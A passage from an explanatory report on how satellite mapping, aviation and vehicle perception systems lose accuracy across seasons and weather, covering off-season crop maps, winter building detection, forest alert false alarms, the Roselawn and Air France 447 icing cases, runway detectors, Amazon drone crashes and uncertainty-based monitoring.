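The wrong maps look plausible in places. At Urbana, in a corn and soybean region of Illinois, the off-season map incorrectly labeled 28% of the scene as fallow or idle land. Harvested corn fields look idle, so this error resembles the confusion between fallow rice fields and bare land in Hunan. At Kearney, the catch-all class "other" grew from under 1% of the scene to 39%. The share of those pixels that were correct rounded to 0.00, yet the model's average confidence in them was 0.77. An older Prithvi crop model with 100 million parameters had an average confidence of 0.46 in the same class, so the larger model's confidence was more misleading.

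Off-season maps lost far more accuracy on crops than on other kinds of land. The F1 of the crop classes fell to between 12% and 19% of its in-season value, while classes such as open water, natural vegetation and built-up land kept between 66% and 93%. Water is dark in the infrared in every month, so a single image from any date is enough to recognise it. Corn and soybeans differ mainly in when they green up and ripen, and three images from outside the growing season capture neither event, so more computing power would not help tell them apart. Off-season images can therefore be used to map lakes with modest losses, but not to map crops.

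The model also ran without the date or location of each image. The underlying Prithvi network accepts both, but the developers left those inputs empty when they fine-tuned it for crops, and they were empty in the test too. Kolluru and colleagues count this as a plausible cause of the losses. With the date as an input, a model could learn that a brown field in January may hold crops in July, but only if its training data included images from January.

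Dropout entropy measures how widely the model's predictions spread when random parts of the network are switched off, and it rose at all eight sites. Kolluru and colleagues recommend using it, or a comparison of several models, instead of confidence. The consistent rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because mean confidence also fell at all eight sites, but by too little to be useful. Entropy values are also hard to interpret without an in-season map of the same place. Kearney's off-season entropy of 0.76 is lower than the in-season entropy of six of the eight sites. A threshold of 1.05 would flag the other seven off-season maps but miss Kearney's, and it would also flag four in-season maps.

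Every satellite image comes with its date, so a user can guard against this failure more simply by checking the three dates against a calendar of local planting and harvest to see whether they fall within the growing season.

### Separating season from distance

Across the 37 sites, accuracy averaged 0.65 in the United States, where the training data came from, 0.55 in South America, 0.46 in Canada and 0.40 in Europe. Kolluru and colleagues attribute much of the drop outside the United States to image dates that did not match local crop calendars.

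The matched pairs show that image dates alone can cause a loss as large as the 24-point gap between the United States and Europe, since the average loss within a pair was 27 points. But the pairs don't show that the European images were mistimed, and some results suggest that distance matters too. With images from the right season, the two European sites in the table scored 0.43 and 0.56, while the four American sites averaged 0.69.

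The images of Kearney came from 26 February, 31 May and 21 August, and those of Ravenna in Italy from 12 February, 23 May and 26 August. Despite the similar dates, Kearney scored 0.84 and Ravenna 0.24. If timing caused Ravenna's low score, the right dates depend on what local farmers grow and cannot be copied from one country to another.

Two factors other than season lower the European and Canadian scores. The European reference map is only about 80% accurate, so even a perfect crop map would score about 0.8 against it. The model's classes also fit some regions badly. Merging the three pairs of classes that the model confused most often, such as forest and wetland, raised accuracy by 19 points in Canada, 11 in South America, 4 in Europe and 2 in the United States. The gain is partly automatic, because merging classes turns some errors into correct answers and can never lower accuracy. But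 macro-F1, which can fall when classes are merged, also improved at all 37 sites.

Other models also lose accuracy with distance. In *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models*, Brood, Dumeur and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of four large satellite models in one part of Europe and tested them in another. All four lost a great deal of accuracy. The loss for crops grew with the distance between the regions, and the loss for tree species was large even between the two nearest regions. Climate and the timing of growth also change with distance, so this result doesn't separate the two causes either.

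Season and distance both seem to matter, and season seems easier to fix because a user can simply pick other dates. Overcoming distance takes labelled examples from the new region. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, found that about 3,000 samples of each class within the area of one Landsat image, in the American corn and soybean belt, are typically enough to train an accurate local model from scratch. Landsat is a long-running American series of mapping satellites, and each image covers roughly 185 by 170 km.

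### Maps that cannot wait for the harvest

Even in the right season, three images taken too close together produce less accurate maps. Kolluru and colleagues tried 818 combinations of dates at 20 sites, varying the gap between images. With in-season images 15 days apart, average accuracy was 0.49. It peaked at 0.60 with gaps of 75 days and stayed close to that for gaps between 45 and 90 days. Three images from one month are nearly duplicates, so they miss the differences in timing that distinguish crops. The best gap was 75 days for corn and soybeans, 90 for wheat and mixed farming, and 60 for cotton and sorghum, although only two sites grew cotton and sorghum.

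An agency that needs a map during the growing season has to compromise on its images or wait. Suppose it needs a crop map on 15 July. If the three images are 75 days apart, they come from mid-February, early May and mid-July, and the first shows fields in winter. If they are 30 days apart, all three come from the growing season but show much the same stage of growth. Waiting until September solves the problem, but the map is then too late to help forecast the harvest.

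Cloud narrows the choice further. When the researchers added artificial cloud to one of the three images, the other two made up for most of the loss. Cloud over all three was much worse, and the researchers advise against using the model when cloud covers more than 25% of the scene. In a rainy season, every image can easily be cloudy.

### Buildings around Warsaw, month by month

Buildings don't change with the seasons as plants do, so a model that finds them might work all year. Romaszewski and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Sentinel-2 images of the Warsaw region from 65 dates between 2019 and 2025. They trained a separate model on each date and scored it on the same day's image of a neighbouring area. They kept the best-scoring model for each calendar month and ran these 12 models on all 65 dates in eight other test areas, which ranged from the city centre to scattered farms.

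The first IoU column below gives the winner's score when the researchers selected it. The second gives its median score on all images of the test areas from the same calendar month. Both scores use images that software had corrected for haze. The shadow lengths are calculated with the formula above for the middle of each month.

| Month | Dates | Noon shadow of a 10 m building | IoU at selection | IoU on the month's test images |
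|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 34 m | 0.400 | 0.329 |
| February | 3 | 22 m | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| March | 9 | 14 m | 0.415 | 0.373 |
| April | 8 | 9 m | 0.419 | 0.398 |
| May | 6 | 7 m | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| June | 5 | 6 m | 0.416 | 0.425 |
| July | 4 | 6 m | 0.399 | 0.411 |
| August | 6 | 8 m | 0.425 | 0.427 |
| September | 8 | 12 m | 0.425 | 0.393 |
| October | 5 | 18 m | 0.425 | 0.351 |
| November | 5 | 28 m | 0.414 | 0.321 |
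| December | 4 | 39 m | 0.422 | 0.174 |

The selection scores vary little across the year, and December's is among the better ones. So a model trained on images from the same day can get about as much information about buildings from a December image as from an August one. The December failures occur when a model is applied to a day other than the one it trained on.

The best December model was trained on an image from 25 December 2021, when snow covered the ground. Snow around dark walls and streets probably gave buildings a sharp outline, which would explain why that date produced the best model. Only half of the December dates in the study had snow, and the model did poorly on images without it. Its score of 0.174 includes results on other parts of its training image, so its score on the remaining three dates was probably lower.

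The selection method made this worse. The researchers scored each model on the image from its own training day, which favors models that fit the peculiarities of that day, and snow is the largest of these. If they had scored the candidates on other December days, they might have chosen a different one. They suggest training winter models on several dates from the same month, or on a composite of those dates, so that no single snowfall dominates.

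The transfer matrix gives each monthly model's median IoU on images from every month. Models from May, June, July and August score 0.39 to 0.44 on images from any of those four months. The February and March models are slightly less accurate but work over a longer period, scoring mostly between 0.32 and 0.41 on images from February to October. Summer models lose accuracy on images taken after September. The December model scores 0.09 to 0.13 on images from almost every other month. For 10 of the 12 months, the best model was the one from that month.

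Shadows can't be the whole explanation. February has longer shadows than October but a higher score (0.408 against 0.351), though the February figure comes from only three dates. Autumn images also vary more from year to year, because the leaves turn earlier in some years than in others.

Distance mattered much less here than for crops. In Wrocław, some 300 km away, the approach reached an IoU of 0.468, as good as the summer scores around Warsaw. Apartment blocks look much the same in both cities, whereas the same crop can follow a different calendar in each region.

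Winter reduced accuracy most in areas with small buildings. The typical IoU over the year was about 0.5 in industrial and dense urban areas and about 0.3 in suburbs and farming areas. The gap between good and bad images also widened earlier in the low-density areas, starting in September. A detached house may fill less than one pixel, so a 39 m shadow from nearby trees can hide it completely. A factory roof covers dozens of pixels and stays visible.

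If a planning office compared a summer map with a winter map to find illegal construction, houses would seem to disappear in December and reappear in May. The remedy is to compare maps from the same month of different years, such as August. Romaszewski and colleagues found that a single model trained on one image from each month between May and August did about as well as the four separate models.

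### Sea ice and rice

Radar works without sunlight and through cloud, so radar images of sea ice can be used to test the effect of season without interference from shadows or cloud. *IceBench* (Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) trained models to recognise open water and ice types such as young ice and old ice in radar images from 16 areas charted by the Danish and Canadian ice services. It divided the images into a melt season (264 files) and a freeze season (212 files).

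One of the two designs compared gives a single label to a whole square of the image, and the other, called a U-Net, labels each pixel. The first design, trained on the melt season in all regions, had an F1 of 80% on melt-season tests and 45% on freeze-season tests. The U-Net's performance changed little between the two seasons. Both designs did consistently well when trained on both seasons.

The main cause seems to be label shift. New ice and young ice are scarce during the melt and common during the freeze, and they are the hardest types to recognise. A model trained on few examples of them does badly once they make up a large part of the image.

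The change of season alone probably does not explain the drop from 80% to 45%. When the researchers trained the same design on only one region's melt season, it kept an F1 of 79% to 90% in both seasons in three of the four regions. The drop may partly reflect an unlucky training run, and elsewhere the study reports a score of around 90% for the melt-trained model. It is safer to conclude that training on both seasons removes most of the risk.

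Images from the same season also differ from one year to the next. In *TRNet*, Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2026) mapped rice paddies in the hills of Sichuan, China, from images with 0.5 m pixels. They trained on images from July 2023 and tested on images of the same places from August 2024, when rice was again in the fields. People had redrawn the reference maps for 2024. The IoU of four models fell by 3.1 to 5.9 points in the training area and by 4.6 to 7.3 points in a steeper area nearby.

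The model that used only the images lost the most in both places. The other three also used the height and slope of the land, which don't change with the season, and the best of them fell from 85.1 to 82.0 in the training area. Last year's model will therefore probably lose a few points when reused at the right time of year, but it can miss most of the crops when used at the wrong time.

### False alarms in forest and flood monitoring

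Monitoring services compare images over time and raise an alert when something changes, so seasonal changes can trigger false alerts. Two widely used forest alert systems are GLAD, which the University of Maryland runs on optical satellite images, and RADD, which Wageningen University runs on Sentinel-1 radar. The website Global Forest Watch publishes both.

Global Forest Watch reports that an assessment in Peru found 13.5% of GLAD alerts to be false. Most of the false alerts (9.5 of the 13.5 percentage points) lay on the edges of real clearings, where a 30 m pixel mixes forest and open land. The remaining 4% of alerts were false for other reasons, and the season could be only one of them. The figure doesn't separate dry months from wet ones, and most of the Peruvian Amazon is evergreen, so it provides little evidence about forests that shed their leaves.

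Leaf-shedding forests are harder to monitor. *Continental estimates of forest cover and forest cover changes*, a study of Africa's dry forests between 1990 and 2000, explains that the same trees look so different with and without leaves that a program may put them in two different classes. The researchers tried to pair images from the same month, but for more than 30% of the data no image from a similar stage of the season existed. The automatic change maps were poor, and regional experts had to check every patch of supposed change by eye. More recently, a pilot project in the Brazilian Amazon, *Coupling remote sensing and eDNA to monitor environmental impact*, found that its disturbance maps missed areas of stable forest, and traced many of those errors to deciduous vegetation.

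A small rise in the error rate on intact forest can swamp an alert service with false alerts, because nearly all forest is intact at any time. In an invented example, a service monitors 1,000,000 forest pixels, 5,000 of which have lost their trees, and detects 90% of the losses.

| | Leafy months | Leaf-fall months |
|---|---|---|
| Intact pixels wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 2% |
| True alerts | 4,500 | 4,500 |
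| False alerts | 995 | 19,900 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 18% | 82% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 98.0% |

During leaf fall, four in five alerts are false, yet overall accuracy is 98%. Global Forest Watch's *How accurate is accurate enough?* therefore advises users to look at false positives and false negatives rather than overall accuracy. The GLAD system is designed to keep false positives few, even though it misses some losses as a result, according to Global Forest Watch's *GLAD Deforestation Alerts, Explained*.

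A better method is to compare each pixel with its own normal value for the time of year. If a forest's greenness index is usually 0.80 in May and 0.40 in August, an August reading of 0.38 looks like a clearing when compared with the May value. But it is only 0.02 below the August value, a quarter of a typical year-to-year variation of 0.08. *Distinguishing Abrupt and Gradual Forest Disturbances With MODIS-Based Phenological Anomaly Series* uses such deviations and warns that single images can show a conifer shedding needles in one year and in full needle the next. The method needs several years of images to establish what is normal, and it can still fail in a drought, when the leaves fall weeks early.

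Radar alerts go wrong in the wet season. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes how pulses of moisture weaken the radar echo over whole patches of forest at once, which a statistical test flags as tree loss. Averaging over the patch doesn't help, because it cancels only errors that differ from pixel to pixel. The system therefore adds a neural network that checks whether the structure of the patch has changed, and raises an alert only if both stages agree. Wet ground can also hide real losses. According to Nusantara Atlas, a site that tracks deforestation in Indonesia, RADD often misses clearings in peat swamps for this reason, while thin cloud or haze can trigger false GLAD alerts.

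Optical and radar systems fail in different conditions, so combining them should help, as combining sensors does in cars. Global Forest Watch merges GLAD and RADD into integrated alerts, which its *See What’s Driving Deforestation Alerts for the First Time* describes as faster and more reliable than any one system. The merger will reduce seasonal false alarms less if both systems often fail at the same place and time, which is possible because leaf fall can also weaken the radar echo.

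Flood maps made from radar images can have similar errors. Calm water looks dark in these images because it reflects the radar beam away from the satellite. Very dry sand and melting snow also look dark, so a program that marks every dark pixel as water can show floods in a desert or on a thawing hillside. Subtracting an image from before the flood removes sand that is always dark, but not snow that has started melting since. If the earlier image is from the dry season, the map will also show the lakes and flooded rice fields of an ordinary wet season as part of the flood.

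Human review is still the usual safeguard. In Bolivia, analysts at MapBiomas, a land-mapping network, check forest alerts by eye against monthly satellite mosaics with 3.7 m pixels and record the reason for each alert they reject. Sorting those rejections by month would give the false-alarm rate for each season, which the Peruvian figure does not, and would require no new images.

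## Aviation: icing, runway vision and delivery drones

An aircraft cannot discard bad weather the way map-makers discard a cloudy image, so aviation regulators specify in advance the conditions it must be able to survive. Engineers call this list a certification envelope. The 1994 crash at Roselawn, Indiana, and the loss of Air France 447 in 2009 did not involve trained models, but an envelope can fail in the same way as a training set, because it reflects the conditions that somebody measured and the tests leave out everything else.

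### The icing envelope

Cloud droplets often stay liquid below 0 °C and freeze when they hit a wing. Since 1964, American manufacturers have designed ice protection around Appendix C, six charts in the rules for large aircraft. *Icing Design Envelopes (14 CFR Parts 25 and 29, Appendix C)* (Jeck, 2002) traces the charts to measurements that government researchers made in the late 1940s, mostly with rotating cylinders that collected ice in flight.

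For a given temperature and droplet size, the charts give the "probable maximum" (99%) amount of water in a cloud, averaged over 17.4 nautical miles in layer clouds and 2.6 in cumulus clouds. At −10 °C with 15-micrometre droplets, the layer-cloud value is 0.6 grams per cubic metre. Averages over longer distances are lower, so a designer planning for 100 nautical miles may multiply this value by 0.46, which gives 0.28 grams per cubic metre.

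Designers skip this reduction when they calculate how much ice builds up while an aircraft circles for 45 minutes waiting to land. At 175 knots, the aircraft covers about 130 nautical miles in that time, so designers assume more than twice as much water as the charts would require.

All of this caution concerns the amount of water, so an aircraft could have a generous margin for water and none for drop size. The 99% applies to clouds with droplet sizes that the charts cover, and it does not measure how often drops are larger. Designers also used a 40-micrometre droplet to work out how far back along the wing ice would form.

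### Roselawn

On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72, a twin-engined turboprop, was circling in icing conditions while waiting to land at Chicago. It rolled out of control and crashed near Roselawn, killing all 68 people on board. The aircraft had flown through freezing drizzle, which Appendix C does not cover. The NTSB (2002), the US accident investigator, estimated that some drops were larger than 100 micrometres and some as large as 2,000.

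A 100-micrometre drop has 16 times the mass of a 40-micrometre one. Light droplets mostly follow the air around a wing, while heavier ones carry straight on and hit further back. The ATR had rubber boots along the front edge of the wing, which inflate to crack the ice off. *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a flight on which ice formed behind the boots as well as on them. The boots removed the front part and left a ridge, and the air separated from the wing behind it. The ailerons, the hinged surfaces that make an aircraft roll, then moved without any command from the pilots. The autopilot disconnected, and within seconds the aircraft had rolled 77° to the right.

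The crew had little warning, and the NTSB concluded that they would probably have left the area if they had seen the ridge or otherwise known that the ice was becoming dangerous. An autopilot can also hide a change in how the controls feel, and the FAA later prohibited its use when pilots see signs of severe icing. Many crews believed that an aircraft approved for icing could fly safely in all icing. The crew in this accident was outside the approved conditions and could not tell, much like the drivers of the Teslas that crashed in fog without an alert.

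The FAA and the NTSB disagreed about whether earlier incidents had made the Roselawn crash foreseeable. The similar but shorter ATR 42 had had five incidents of roll instability in severe icing since 1988. The FAA argued that these did not make the crash foreseeable, and said researchers knew very little about large drops when they gathered the data for Appendix C. The NTSB found that the incidents had shown that ice behind the boots could make the ailerons unstable, and that the accident might not have happened if the FAA had acted more positively on icing recommendations from 1981. The NTSB's original finding (1996) also blamed the manufacturer for failing to disclose what it knew about freezing precipitation. After petitions from the manufacturer and the French authorities, the board revised its wording to emphasize the ridge of ice and drops outside the Appendix C envelope.

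The NTSB has the stronger argument. Lack of knowledge explains why the 1964 charts left out drizzle, but by early 1994 five crews had reported trouble in broadly similar weather.

### Twenty years to widen the envelope

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1964 | Appendix C comes into use |
| 1981 | The NTSB makes recommendations on aircraft icing |
| December 1988 to January 1994 | Five ATR 42 incidents in severe icing |
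| 31 October 1994 | Roselawn crash |
| December 1997 | The FAA asks an advisory committee to define a large-drop envelope |
| 29 June 2010 | The FAA proposes a rule |
| 4 November 2014 | The FAA publishes the final rule, in force from 5 January 2015 |

The final rule, the FAA's *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), added Appendix O, an envelope for freezing drizzle and freezing rain. A manufacturer can certify its aircraft for all, some or none of these conditions. In the last two cases, the aircraft must have a means of detecting that it has left the approved conditions, a warning that was missing at Roselawn, and must be able to get out of the ice safely.

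The requirement covers only aircraft with a maximum take-off weight below 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) or with controls that the pilots move by muscle power. Most of the advisory group wanted to include heavier aircraft because they thought the size of the wing and control surfaces mattered more than weight. The FAA replied that heavier aircraft had no record of accidents or incidents in large drops, so the cost of including them would exceed the benefit. That record is good evidence for existing designs, which have flown in freezing drizzle for decades, but weak evidence for a new design with an unusual wing. The FAA kept the power to impose special conditions on such designs.

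The rule does not apply to aircraft already in service. For them, the FAA relied on separate orders requiring pilots to switch on ice protection at the first sign of ice and to leave severe icing, which they must recognise by eye. The NTSB wanted the new standards to cover existing aircraft with rubber de-icing boots.

Boeing objected that testing in natural large drops required extensive flying to find a very rare condition, a problem similar to collecting snow images for cars. Icing wind tunnels could produce some kinds of freezing drizzle but not realistic freezing rain. One commenter doubted that the flights behind Appendix O could support the same level of probability as Appendix C. The FAA answered that the two sets of data were statistically similar. However, it excluded University of Wyoming measurements when it set the water content, because the university's aircraft lacked the probes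 needed to tell drops from ice particles. The FAA made flight tests in natural large drops optional.

### Air France 447 and the airspeed probes

The second case concerns sensors. An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes in which the oncoming air builds up pressure. At low speeds, and ignoring corrections that the computers make near the speed of sound,

v = √(2 (p_t − p_s) / ρ)

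where p_t is the pressure in the tube, p_s the pressure of the surrounding air and ρ the density of the air. If ice blocks the tube and the pressure difference falls to a quarter, the indicated speed halves, although the aircraft is flying as fast as before.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. At 2:10:05 its speed readings became wrong, likely because ice crystals had blocked the probes, according to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigator. The autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots lost control of the flight path. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

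An A330 has three Pitot probes, which protects it against a fault in one of them but much less against weather, because all three fly through the same cloud.

The probes had passed their certification tests, but the BEA said the criteria were "not representative of the conditions that are really encountered at high altitude", FlightGlobal reported. The criteria covered clouds only up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. The BEA added that the effect of ice crystals on a probe was difficult to assess because so little was known about the crystals' size in clouds. It asked Europe's regulator, EASA, to study high-altitude clouds and then change the criteria.

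As at Roselawn, there had been earlier signs. Electronic Design's *Air France 477 Crash Analysis* (the title has the flight number wrong) quotes the BEA as calling the blockage of probes by ice crystals "known but misunderstood by the aviation community". According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, authorities knew of the weakness but had not made replacing the probes mandatory.

The probes were only one cause of the crash. The speed readings were inconsistent only temporarily, and the other causes listed by the BEA include inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. AVweb adds that the copilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The envelope did not cover the conditions the probes met, and the safety case assumed that pilots would quickly diagnose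 the loss of airspeed.

The 2014 rule dealt with this gap too. The FAA had first proposed a narrow set of ice-crystal conditions for airspeed probes. EASA objected that they would not cover known failures, and the FAA adopted the broader ice-crystal envelope it was introducing for engines. Most of the recent airspeed failures fell within the envelope's altitude and temperature range. But nobody had measured how much ice was in the air during those failures, and the envelope came from a theoretical model that researchers were still checking against flight data.

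One commenter suggested that, for engines, pilots could detect ice crystals and leave the area, as with large drops. The FAA rejected this because it did not believe crystals could be detected early enough. The air-temperature sensor sometimes gives odd readings in ice crystals, but it did so in only some of the recorded engine events, and the engine often lost power very soon after the odd readings.

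### How a camera finds a runway

Most airliners that land automatically in thick fog follow radio beams from the ground, which fog hardly affects. Many smaller airports lack that equipment. A learned perception system could help there by finding the runway with a camera, either to guide the aircraft or to check its satellite navigation.

Such a system typically works in three steps. A detector like those that find cars draws a box around the runway. A second network locates the runway's four corners inside the box. Software then calculates the camera's position from the corners' locations in the image and the runway's surveyed dimensions.

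The first difficulty is size. An object of width W at distance d covers

w = f × W / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. For a camera with an image 2,448 pixels wide and a 60° view, f is about 2,120. The table applies this to a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long. The aircraft is descending at the usual angle of 3° towards a point 300 m beyond the start of the runway. The last three columns use Koschmieder's law to give the share of contrast that remains in haze or fog at the near end of the runway.

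| Distance to runway | Height | Width in image | Length in image | Contrast, 10 km visibility | Contrast, 5 km | Contrast, 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 307 m | 17 px | 41 px | 19% | 4% | 0% |
| 1 nautical mile | 113 m | 52 px | 80 px | 57% | 33% | 2% |
| ½ nautical mile | 64 m | 103 px | 112 px | 76% | 57% | 16% |

A one-pixel error in the runway's width in the image changes the estimated distance by about 320 m at three nautical miles and by 9 m at half a mile. Haze that a car driver would hardly notice removes 96% of the contrast at three miles, because the light travels much further than it does on a road. When visibility is 1.5 km, the runway becomes usable only at a height of about 64 m (210 feet). On an ordinary instrument approach, a pilot who cannot see the runway or its lights at 200 feet must abandon the landing. Bright runway lights are visible from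 further away than the figures in the table, which are for unlit surfaces.

A runway's appearance changes with the seasons. In summer it may be a pale strip between dark fields. After a snowfall, a cleared runway is a dark strip on white ground, and an uncleared one has no visible edges or painted numbers. A detector trained only on green airfields may have learned to expect a runway lighter than its surroundings, the reverse of a cleared runway in snow. Around the equinoxes, an aircraft landing due west in the evening has the setting sun directly ahead just when the camera must detect the runway's corners.

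### What runway detectors learn from

Collecting images of real approaches in every season at many airports is expensive, so researchers generate synthetic ones. The best-known open collection is LARD, which French researchers published in 2023. Its training set has about 14,000 images, all rendered with Google Earth Studio, a tool that uses satellite and aerial photographs to draw views from any position. The test set has roughly 2,200 rendered images and 1,800 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. About 90% of the collection is synthetic.

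Rendering has a large advantage over labelling real images by hand because the virtual camera's position is known, so the program can calculate the position of the runway's corners exactly and automatically. The weakness is that map companies prefer photographs without cloud, and usually without snow, so a detector trained on the rendered images mostly learns what runways look like on clear days. A high score on similar images is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a January approach in drizzle.

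The real frames cannot fill the gap. Spread evenly over four seasons, four kinds of weather, and day and night, they would provide about 56 frames for each of the 32 combinations, many of them near-duplicates from the same landing. Those frames could reveal a gross failure but are far too few to establish the low error rates that aviation expects.

Runway detectors also have no service record comparable to that of ice protection. The evidence against Appendix C came from decades of flights, including incidents that airlines and manufacturers reported to investigators. Laboratory scores for runway detectors have not been checked this way, and there is little public evidence on how well learned runway detection works in snow, fog and low sun.

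### What regulators ask of machine learning

Developers following EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning must define the learned component's operating domain and show that the training and testing data are complete and representative of it. The paper sets no minimum number of images for fog or snow. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety is a plan for developing methods and also sets no coverage requirement. It favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service.

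EASA's approach would catch a developer who lists snow in the operating domain and then trains on summer images, but it would not by itself catch a condition missing from the list. ATR tested its aircraft against the conditions in Appendix C, and the tests were of little help at Roselawn because those conditions did not include drizzle. A developer therefore needs a source for the list other than its own data, such as climate records for each airport, and a way to correct the list in less than 20 years. The number of examples needed for each condition is a statistical question for the validation stage.

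### The Amazon drone crashes

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report, the first drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and was coming in to land when its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). Four minutes later, the same happened to the second drone at 183 feet (56 m).

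The drones measured their height with lidar. Faulty readings led the software to treat the drones as having landed and switch off their motors. The NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". According to DroneDJ (2025), the update had made the lidar more sensitive.

Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by it. But the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The record copied by RecallCheck lists visual conditions, but that category is based on visibility and distance from cloud, so it does not rule out light rain. A brief shower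 at the range could also have missed the nearest weather station. The software fault is well established. Rain's role is not, though it is physically plausible because light rain can return lidar echoes.

Amazon had described safe flight in light rain as one of the key attributes it tested during development. If rain did play a part, the update would have undone an ability the drone had already demonstrated. Tests in a given condition apply only to the software version used, so a change to how a sensor's readings are processed calls for repeating them.

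Besides lidar, Amazon's previous model, the MK27, carried two squat switches, metal prongs that are pushed in when the drone touches the ground. Its software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, a person familiar with the design told Bloomberg. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

As an invented example of such a vote, suppose the lidar wrongly indicates the ground on one flight in 1,000, and each of the two switches does so on one in 10,000, independently. At least two of the three would then be wrong together on about one flight in 5 million. If the designer replaced the switches with a second lidar, and rain made it wrong on half the flights when the first was wrong, both would be wrong on one flight in 2,000. The vote is valuable because the rain that affects a lidar does not press a metal switch. The three Pitot probes on Air France 447 were not independent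 in this way.

Amazon disputed this reading of the crashes. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident, and that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Her caution is fair, since nobody has tested the older design under the same conditions. But if the two-out-of-three vote worked as described, a wrong lidar reading alone would not have stopped the motors. Another spokesperson told GeekWire that the test range exists to push aircraft past their limits and that the company expects such incidents there. That is a fair defence of crashes at a test site, but coming in to land is not an extreme manoeuvre.

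Amazon continued customer deliveries in Texas and Arizona until 17 January 2025, when it paused them to change the drone's software. It said the crashes were not the primary reason. The company had discovered in Arizona that dust could interfere with the altitude sensors, which it said could produce wrong readings in "extremely rare cases". According to Claims Journal, the FAA approved the changes, including some to the altitude sensing, on 12 March. FLYING reports that commercial flights resumed in April.

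No public evidence shows that a trained model produced the false altitude, so the crashes are evidence about sensors and software updates more than about machine learning. Amazon says the drone now combines several sensor inputs so that one faulty lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but it declined to explain how. In November 2025 it began deliveries in the Detroit suburb of Pontiac, Michigan, where the sensors have to measure height through falling snow. Outsiders cannot judge whether the other inputs would stay reliable when snow disrupts the lidar.

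## Detecting conditions a system cannot handle, and stopping

Better sensors and more winter data extend what a perception system can handle, but some storms will still be too severe. The system then has to recognise the conditions, decide whether to carry on, warn a person or hand over control, and reach a safe state. Succeeding at one step is not enough, as Air France 447 showed. The autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became wrong, but the crew then lost control of the aircraft.

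Each step from detection to stopping also takes time. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for the separate intervals between fog or glare coming into view, the software recognising it, the alert and the disengagement. Suppose a car enters fog at 100 km/h, its software takes 1 second to recognise the fog and 0.5 seconds to sound an alert, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking hard (7 m/s²). The car travels 42 m before the alert, which is the only distance faster software can shorten. It then travels 42 m before the driver brakes and 55 m while braking, for a total of nearly 140 m.

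### The model's own confidence

The easiest warning signal to obtain is the confidence that a model assigns to its outputs. A monitoring program can average it over recent images and raise an alarm when the average drops. This works only if confidence falls along with accuracy, and in the Prithvi crop model, confidence barely fell when accuracy did.

Object detectors also give no confidence value for objects they miss, because those objects have no box. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, 75% of the boxes that YOLO11m drew around people were correct in clear daylight and 74% were correct at night. But the detector found 55% of the people in daylight and 36% at night. A monitor that checked only the boxes would have shown almost no change.

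Developers can instead measure misses on labelled images and use them to set the confidence a box needs before the detector keeps it. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, did this with conformal risk control, which picks the highest threshold τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled images, R(τ) is the average share of objects that the detector misses on them, and α is the highest miss rate the developer will accept. With 100 images and α = 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects on average on the labelled images.

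On photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, a detector with a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Setting a separate threshold for each condition kept the miss rate at 19% throughout, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. At night, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects, and reducing the miss rate to 20% produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, too many for the detector to be fit for night driving. The detector had been trained on general photographs, and one trained on night driving would presumably do better.

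The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the labelled ones, so it does not cover thick fog if the threshold was set in thin fog. The method also needs the current weather as an input. The researchers tried to estimate it from the camera alone, but their estimates did not isolate fog.

### Several passes or several models

Dropout entropy, which rose at all eight off-season crop sites, comes from several passes over the same image. The formula is

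H = −Σ over classes (p × ln p)

where p is a class's probability averaged over the passes. If two passes both give 50% corn and 50% soybeans, H is 0.69. If one pass gives 90% corn and the other 90% soybeans, the average is the same and H is again 0.69, although the passes now contradict each other. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes separates the cases, leaving 0 when they agree and 0.37 when they don't.

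Kolluru and colleagues ran the crop model 20 times and reported the entropy H without this subtraction. Dropout acted only on the last part of the network, and each pass chose the same class as the normal run for 98.2% to 99.6% of pixels. Since the passes hardly disagreed, most of the off-season rise in entropy probably came from flatter probabilities that a single ordinary pass would also have shown. The researchers call their figures a lower bound on the model's uncertainty.

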